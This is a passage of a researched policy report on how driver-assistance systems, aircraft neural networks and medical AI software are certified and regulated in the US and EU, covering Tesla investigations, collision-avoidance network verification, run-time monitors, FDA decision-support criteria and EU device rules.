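The disputes over Tesla's driver assistance involve the same assumption. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, changes lanes and handles junctions under the driver's supervision. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating 2.88 million cars equipped with it. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reposted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes the cars had driven into junctions against a red light.

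A control score depends on how often drivers successfully stepped in when the car started to run a red light. Crash reports do not include those cases, so six crashes among 2.88 million cars do not prove that drivers keep control. Only the manufacturer is likely to have the missing data.

Public records of the deaths also lack detail. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported on a car that crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the details were redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same redactions in three more cases. "Engaged" means the system was on, which leaves open whether it caused the crash and whether an attentive driver could have prevented it.

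In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a car using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance, killed a woman. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jurors assigned him two thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one third, so the presence of a supervising driver did not relieve the manufacturer of all responsibility.

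US regulators do not have to decide whether a feature is a convenience or a safety function. NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, whatever its maker calls the feature. But the agency mostly acts after cars are on the road, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Tesla's Cybercab tests that arrangement. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors, so its occupants' control over every hazard on the road would be scored 3. Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after certifying that it met all applicable federal standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, described in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to such a car.

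A month later the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes, and the agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is right, this could be the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, since a car can speed past a school with every part working as built. In a Level 2 car, the driver would be expected to slow down.

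### Cars under Section B

In Europe a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, so AI safety components in cars should easily meet the AI Act's assessment condition. That makes emergency braking and lane assistance high-risk if they use AI. A voice assistant that only changes the radio station would meet neither test for a safety component.

ERTICO, a European public-private partnership on intelligent transport, tells its partners that the July 2026 law clearly separates driver comfort from safety-critical controls and excludes systems used solely for convenience or general assistance. But it does not mention the override in Article 6(1b), which keeps lane assistance a safety component.

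ERTICO also gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties take effect for vehicle safety components, but that date applies to Section A products, and cars are in Section B. Under the Act, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those rules have no deadline, unlike the equivalent rules for machinery.

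Vehicle law imposes its own requirements in the meantime. BMW, for instance, had to satisfy international rules on automated lane keeping before it could sell its Level 3 system. But from August 2028 a lift maker will have to show that the training data for its door camera are suitable, while a carmaker will have no such duty under the AI Act for the network that brakes for pedestrians, unless the Commission has added one to vehicle law by then.

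## Neural networks in aircraft

Aircraft engineers grade a function by how severe the worst effect of its failure would be, however rare the situation. That severity determines both the failure rate allowed and the function's development assurance level (DAL). A carmaker, by contrast, can give a braking function a low grade because drivers rarely need it and can usually brake for themselves.

### From the worst effect to the software level

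Engineers list the ways each function can fail and place each failure in one of five classes. The rates below are those regulators use for large airliners. The last two columns count the objectives in DO-178C, which is, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the main standard American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve airborne software. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

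| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives | With an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | below 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
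| Minor: slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | below 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The strictest figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly one in ten of them, so the allowance for all systems together was 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour. Regulators assumed that about a hundred different failures could destroy an aircraft and divided the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

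These rates suit random hardware faults. For software, whose faults are systematic, DO-178C sets no failure rate and calls for more thorough development. At level D, developers write down what the software must do and test it against those requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from. Developers must also trace each one to the code, review the code and run tests that execute every statement. At level B the tests must also take every branch of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Neural networks run into difficulty at the step from D to C, which is the largest.

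### A function that gained authority

A class can go out of date when the function changes. The best-known case involved ordinary hand-written software called MCAS, a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, where it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing still classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds.

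A failure classed as major does not need the detailed fault analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic failures. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings from it activated the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Aviation has no controllability score like the one carmakers use, but Boeing's assumption about pilots had a similar effect. A learned component can end up in too low a safety class in the same way, for example if a network that advises a pilot starts to steer the autopilot.

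### Objectives that a network cannot meet

An onboard neural network consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and thousands or millions of weights set in training. The program can meet DO-178C like any other code, but the weights cannot. Engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer).

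One problem with neural networks is tracing their weights to requirements. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and each line back to a requirement, so code without a requirement stands out as possible unintended behaviour. Nobody can do this with a weight, because each one contributes a little to almost every output. A slide deck from the committee writing the new machine-learning standard, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), similarly says that the machine produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

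Test coverage is the other problem. In ordinary software, low coverage shows that the tests have missed some of the code. A network uses nearly all its neurons on every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, and developers would learn nothing from meeting the objective.

One way around these problems is to stay at level D, where the objectives that cause them don't apply. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can meet the level D objectives despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional development. Another way is to reinterpret the objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts level C for a network that reads airport signs by treating the trained network as the low-level requirements and testing it against the high-level ones.

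This may satisfy the wording, but it weakens the evidence. A reviewer can notice that a rule like "turn right if the intruder approaches from the left" is wrong, but can't spot the same error by reading 13,000 weights. The test images therefore also have to catch the errors that a review would have caught.

### Replacing a two-gigabyte table

Collision avoidance became the standard research case because, unlike sign reading, it has an exact specification. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, that also advises turns. Its developers calculated the best advice for every situation in advance and stored the results in a table.

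The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a replacement made of 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

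Earlier work had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any number within its input range, so untested cases always remain between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties for all inputs in a region at once. Their solver searches for an input that violates a property, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds.

The difficulty comes from the network's 300 hidden units. Each passes on its input if it is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues' method lets units break the on-off rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit keeps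 needing repair. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

The table gives five of the ten properties that they tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Solver time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
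| The network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| After advising a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False, counterexample found | 11 hours |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this behavior acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In that case the mistake was in the property, and the usefulness of a proof depends on how well the requirement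 is specified.

Solvers have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that they typically took between 1 and 100 seconds to answer a question about one of these networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition still included these networks. The largest network in that competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks.

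A solver can try to prove that small changes to an image's pixels won't alter a vision network's label. This is weaker than proving that the network finds every aircraft, which a solver cannot do because nobody can write a formula for which images contain an aircraft.

The solvers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 the organisers tightened their treatment of rounding errors, because under the old rules a proof and a counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. A manufacturer that wanted credit for a solver's proof would have to convince the regulator that the solver is reliable.

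### Safe answers, unsafe flights

Each property concerns one output from one network, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks' outputs and the aircraft's motion together.

They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had only a finite number of possible inputs. Then they started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet (150 metres) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If such a chain reached a distance of ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), where the system first becomes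 active, an ordinary encounter could end in a near-collision.

The search usually found such a chain in less than a minute, and the near-collision also happened in a replay on the original networks, without rounding. The tests assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only for aircraft flying at about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

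Random simulation would probably have missed some of these problems. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of only 0.07 near-collisions, so most batches of that size would have found none. The networks were an early prototype, and the result does not apply to any system in service, but it shows that a network can be unsafe even if each of its answers has passed a check.

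Safety proofs for the whole loop are possible on a smaller scale. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) verified two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

### A checker that can take over

If engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can put a run-time monitor beside it, a simple program that they can verify by conventional means. The monitor continuously checks the network's behaviour and hands control to a verified backup if the network is about to cross a limit. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Unlike the boiler's flame guard, which can always shut off the gas, the backup may have to keep flying the aircraft.

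In an invented example, a neural network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second. A monitor measures the aircraft's distance from the centre line by satellite navigation, without using the camera. A backup system brakes the aircraft in a straight line. The wheels leave the pavement if the aircraft drifts more than 8 metres from the centre line.

The monitor has to act well before that. If it needs half a second to react and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, the aircraft rolls 5 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking. If the aircraft is heading 10 degrees off course, it drifts sideways by 5.2 metres over those 30 metres. So the monitor must take over by the time the aircraft is 2.8 metres from the centre line.

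Suppose that leaving the taxiway counts as hazardous, so that the steering function needs level B and may fail at most once in 10 million hours. If the network would leave the pavement once in 1,000 hours on its own, the monitor and backup together may fail at most once in 10,000 takeovers:

0.001 per hour × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The monitor also changes the level to which each part must be developed. Under ARP4754, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, if a hazardous failure requires two independent parts to go wrong, the designer can develop one to level B and the other to a level as low as D. The monitor and backup would need level B. The network could be developed to level D, because its errors now only stop the aircraft on the taxiway. For a catastrophic failure, the monitor would need level A and the network at least level C.

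One limit of this arrangement is the speed of the taxiing aircraft. At 15 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 64 metres to stop and drifts 11 metres sideways as it does so, more than the 8 metres available. A monitor that checks only the distance from the centre line therefore cannot act early enough. It would also have to limit the heading or the speed, which would make it more complicated and interrupt the network more often.

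Another limit is that an aircraft in the air may have no safe fallback. If a network lands the aircraft, the monitor can trigger another attempt while there is still enough height and engine power. A landing without engines allows no second attempt, so detecting the network's mistake would help only if the backup could also land the aircraft. If it could, the designers would have to explain why they need the network.

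The checker can also be as hard to build as the function it checks. A satellite receiver can detect whether an aircraft is leaving a taxiway, but a monitor for a camera that looks for other aircraft would have to detect when the camera had missed one. That requires a second detector, which would be hard to prove reliable for the same reasons as the first.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Checking a collision avoidance network's advice also requires knowing the right advice, which the developers have in the original table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared networks with the table at every point and stored each input where the two differed (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). On board, a check module looks for the current situation among the stored inputs. If it is there, the system uses the answer stored with it, and otherwise it uses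 the network's.

They built this for the same two kinds of simplified system that Julian and Kochenderfer had verified.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

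The corrections can take up far more memory than the networks. The climb and descent networks are wrong at only 2.23 percent of points, but correcting those points takes about 800,000 entries. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system from 223 to about 20 MiB. Even a poor network gives correct results if the list of corrections is long enough, so the network's quality affects only how much memory the system needs.

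The guarantee covers only the points on the grid. The system rounds any situation between them to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points. The systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The turning system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (220 km/h), and covering the full range of speeds and distances would multiply the number of points per network by more than 20,000. Matching the table does not prevent collisions if the table's own advice is unsafe, so the closed-loop analysis is still necessary. Rounding should make that analysis easier, since Bak and Tran's method works on rounded inputs.

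The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which exists for few functions. It cannot help with a runway camera.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Neither the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has finished general rules for learned components, though EASA is further along. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks below levels A and B, and only those trained in advance on labelled examples. EASA also does not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. It is therefore unclear how much credit EASA would give a runtime monitor, whose main benefit is to lower the network's level.

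In its AI Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants for evidence about training data, robustness and how well a network handles new inputs. Christensen and colleagues point out that evidence for the last of these is hard to provide, because EASA acknowledges that the available mathematical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. The agency published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no human present.

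Binding rules are being developed separately. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says it responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal was the first of two stages. The second, planned for 2026, was to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators and listed the first proposal and the new Concept Paper, but no second proposal.

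Aircraft are linked to the AI Act only indirectly, because they are in Section B. Article 108 of the Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Parliament and Council amended the regulation again in the July 2026 Omnibus. The Commission had proposed extending this duty beyond airworthiness, air traffic management and drones to areas such as air operations and aerodromes. The AI Act sets no date for the resulting rules.

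Aviation's levels and the Act's definition should agree more often than they do for cars, because both depend on the consequences of a failure. A collision-avoidance network is a safety component under both. A network that only suggests a fuel-saving altitude, which the pilot can ignore, would have a low level and would probably fall outside the Act's definition.

The FAA has worked through a case of this second kind. Collins Aerospace replaced a heavy calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, and classified the function as level D. The FAA and Collins then agreed on the evidence needed to approve the network in an issue paper, a document that settles a new certification question for one project. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only a small part of the system. The FAA prefers to build its policy from such cases,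 starting with low levels and models that stop learning before they enter service.

The industry hopes that a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will give both authorities the same basis. Its first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, up to level C. The August 2025 slides gave June 2026 as the publication date, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on reinforcement learning and worked examples are due in mid-2027. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

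Publishing the standard may not settle the matter in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on how developers build a network and requires too little evaluation of the finished one. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. DO-178C also relies heavily on the development process, but a reviewer can read the code that process produces. If the two authorities keep asking for different evidence, a manufacturer that wants to sell the same network in the United States and Europe will have to produce both kinds.

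## Medical software that is a product in its own right

When a hospital installs a program on an ordinary computer and uses it to decide how to treat patients, the program itself is the medical device. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, it is high-risk if it needs a third-party conformity assessment. Lawyers don't have to ask whether it is a safety component, as they would for a car's braking network, so its maker cannot use the July 2026 exclusion for convenience and optimisation to avoid the high-risk classification.

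One such program examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a specialist when an artery looks blocked, which is a common cause of stroke. Another is a language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses. Regulators must decide whether each is a medical device and, if so, how strictly to check it.

### What a missed stroke costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stroke program examines 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a blocked artery. It flags 90 of those, misses 10, and wrongly flags another 90. If the hospital uses it for triage, a radiologist still reads every scan but reads the flagged ones first. With ten scans waiting, about two will be flagged, so at six minutes a scan, a patient whose stroke the program missed waits up to 12 minutes longer than without it. If the hospital has radiologists read only the flagged scans, the 10 patients whose blocked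 arteries the program missed get no treatment.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first program of this kind, from Viz.ai. The company sold it for triage and notification, and doctors were not to rely on it alone for a diagnosis.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, grades software by the harm its failure could do. It sets no failure rate. Engineers assume the software will fail and consider what would happen next, taking account of safeguards outside it.

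| Class | Worst result of a software failure | Main development work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No unacceptable risk | Written requirements and tests of the whole system |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also a documented architecture, and tests of the units and of how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit |

A medical procedure can count as a safeguard outside the software. The maker of the triage program can therefore argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every scan, much as a carmaker can justify a lower grade for braking by counting on the driver. The maker of a program that replaces the radiologist's reading cannot make this argument, and its program is in class C.

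The standard also has rules for software that someone else wrote for another purpose, including a language model bought from an AI company. In classes B and C, the device maker must specify what that software has to do and how well. This is manageable for a database but hard for a model that accepts any question in any wording.

### The four American criteria

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software avoids regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

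1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

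The stroke program fails the first criterion because it analyses images. It would still be a device if it used the radiologist's written findings instead, because the FDA also counts as a device any software that uses those findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The FDA reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision has no time to review the basis of the advice.

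The language model can meet the first criterion if it receives only notes, symptoms and ordinary laboratory results. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, as do five successive intervals between heartbeats. A doctor who pastes such readings into the notes could give the model a kind of input that its maker never intended.

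### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. According to King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, software failed the criterion if it gave a risk score for a disease, a time-critical recommendation, or one recommended option where the FDA wanted several. The law firm objected that the statute only requires software to support or provide recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the chairman of the Senate's health committee was among the critics.

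The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected one on 29 January. Under that version, software that gives a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples, which closely matches our language model, is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may give just one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that a doctor reviews and finalises the result.

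The FDA will also leave alone risk-scoring software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.

The FDA also now considers urgency under the fourth criterion. In 2022 it was part of the third, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The move changes few outcomes, because software for urgent decisions still fails the criteria.

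Whether one diagnosis is the only appropriate answer depends on the patient, so a maker who relies on the new policy is claiming that its model gives a single answer only when it should. No regulator tests that claim before the product goes on sale. The guidance is also non-binding, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy again.

### Can a doctor check a language model?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, what data they used, and which patient information the software considered. The agency gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The program counts as a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables that influenced each recommendation.

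A general language model looks worse on every count, because its developers rarely list their training data in full and nobody can read the key variables out of its weights. But it can quote the guideline behind each suggestion, and a doctor can check a guideline without understanding the model. The FDA accepts alternative approaches that allow an independent review, so a product has a reasonable case if it links each diagnosis to a source, but a poor one if it prints only a ranked list.

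Enabling doctors to review software's advice does not ensure that they do. The FDA itself describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI. They had time to work through six written cases with help from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group, for whom the researchers had planted errors in the model's advice on three cases, scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested the fourth criterion's assumption that doctors who can review the advice will do so.

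### Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above, whereas makers of most class I devices assess their own. Rule 11 covers software, and the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes and explains it. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

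Taken literally, the rule would put most diagnostic software in class III, since almost any wrong diagnosis can lead to a death. The official guidance, whose revision the European Commission announced in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025), therefore also bases the class on how ill the patients are and how much the decision depends on the software. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment is in class III, while software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa.

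Rule 11 has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so the language model that may be unregulated in the United States must be assessed by a notified body in the EU. That assessment also makes it a high-risk AI system, so the boundary between classes I and IIa decides its status under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act.

The boundary may move, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11. Lawyers disagree about its effect. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects it to let software now in class IIa move to class I, including many apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest, with almost all medical software staying in class IIa or above. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for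 medical device software*, from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, says several key terms are too open to interpretation, which would explain the disagreement. If the first reading is right, some AI products would no longer need a notified body and would also lose their high-risk status.

### One model under several labels

A maker can move identical software between these categories by describing it differently.

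| Purpose the maker states | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder the queue of brain scans | Device | Device, probably class IIb |
| Diagnose stroke to guide treatment | Device | Device, class III |
| Suggest diagnoses to doctors and show the sources | Probably unregulated | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Suggest diagnoses to patients | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
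| Answer questions on any subject | Not a device | Not a device |

The last three rows can describe the same language model. The third and fourth rows differ only in who reads the model's advice, which matters because the American exemption covers advice to professionals but not to patients or carers.

In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that an object for investigating the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Brain Products had tried to stop BioSemi, another maker of equipment that records brain signals, from selling its recorder without certification as a medical device.

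In the United States, as in the EU, a disclaimer alone does not settle the maker's purpose, because regulators can also infer intent from advertising. Products that combine a disclaimer with medical features are hard to classify. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot where people can connect their medical records. The company said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a person who uploads blood results and asks what is wrong is asking for a diagnosis.

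### How people use general chatbots

OpenAI said at that launch that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The best evidence on whether such conversations help comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source.

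| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Many left out important details, and many failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Testing the model alone, which is easiest for a developer, would have missed the problem. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

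ChatGPT Health, a newer product, made triage errors even without a confused user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports 960 answers to 60 written cases, with details such as the patient's sex varied. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in 52 percent of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. The cases were deliberately demanding, so that percentage does not describe ordinary users.

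Doctors benefit more from these models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 92 doctors worked through written cases (*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*). Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and took about two minutes longer per case.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 real patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model built into their record system, where it checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, though patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly. The clinic company and OpenAI ran the study.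 The tool's makers had chosen a medical purpose for a general model, designed a tool around it and measured the results, which is roughly what device law requires.

### Should the label decide?

Relying on stated purpose lets a company know before launch which rules apply, and it keeps general tools out of a regulatory system that was not designed for them. A device maker must produce clinical evidence for a particular use in particular patients. A general model would need such evidence for every disease its users might mention, and again after significant updates. People have long looked up symptoms in books and search engines, and no regulator treats those as devices. People without a chatbot often choose badly, as Bean and colleagues' control group shows.

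One objection to classifying software by its stated purpose is that patients rely on its answers, whatever the label says. The test can also reward the wrong conduct. A company that tests its model on medical questions, publishes the results and sells it for that use takes on the cost of regulation, while a competitor with an identical model and a disclaimer avoids it. If the first company is also honest about its model's mistakes, it may look like the riskier of the two.

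The main question is whether regulators can infer a medical purpose from a product's design without also regulating every chatbot that can discuss a headache. A connection to medical records, or advertising built on patients' stories, is better evidence of that purpose than the ability to answer medical questions. A test based on such evidence would cover a dedicated health section but not the general chatbot beside it, although many people would still ask the general chatbot about their health.

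### Still in Section A

Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements will apply to them directly. A proposal to change this is still going through the legislature.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the new Rule 11, would also move medical devices to Section B. Health Action International, a campaign group, argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that such products would be high-risk in name only. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, notes in *AI in Medicine* that the Commission could still add rules later.

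Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, in its position on the separate AI Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network. Negotiators dropped it in the deal of 7 May, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed the industry's disappointment that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical technology had not.

*Artificial intelligence*, a paper by Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, plays down the difference for developers because Section B would have transferred the same requirements into device law. That would be true only if the Commission wrote the requirements into that law, but Gleiss Lutz describes only a duty to take them into account, like the one for cars.

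On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee approved its version of the device reform. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients. Its members sell such checks, but the warning suggests that the exemption the negotiators rejected in May is still disputed. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text.

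## A chatbot inside a toy

Toy makers now connect bears, rabbits and robots to general-purpose language models. A microphone in the toy records the child, and software sends the words over the internet to a model that another company runs. The toy maker can add instructions, for example that the bear is cheerful and the child is five. The model writes a reply, and the toy plays it through a speaker. The toy maker did not train the model, which its developer did not design for small children.

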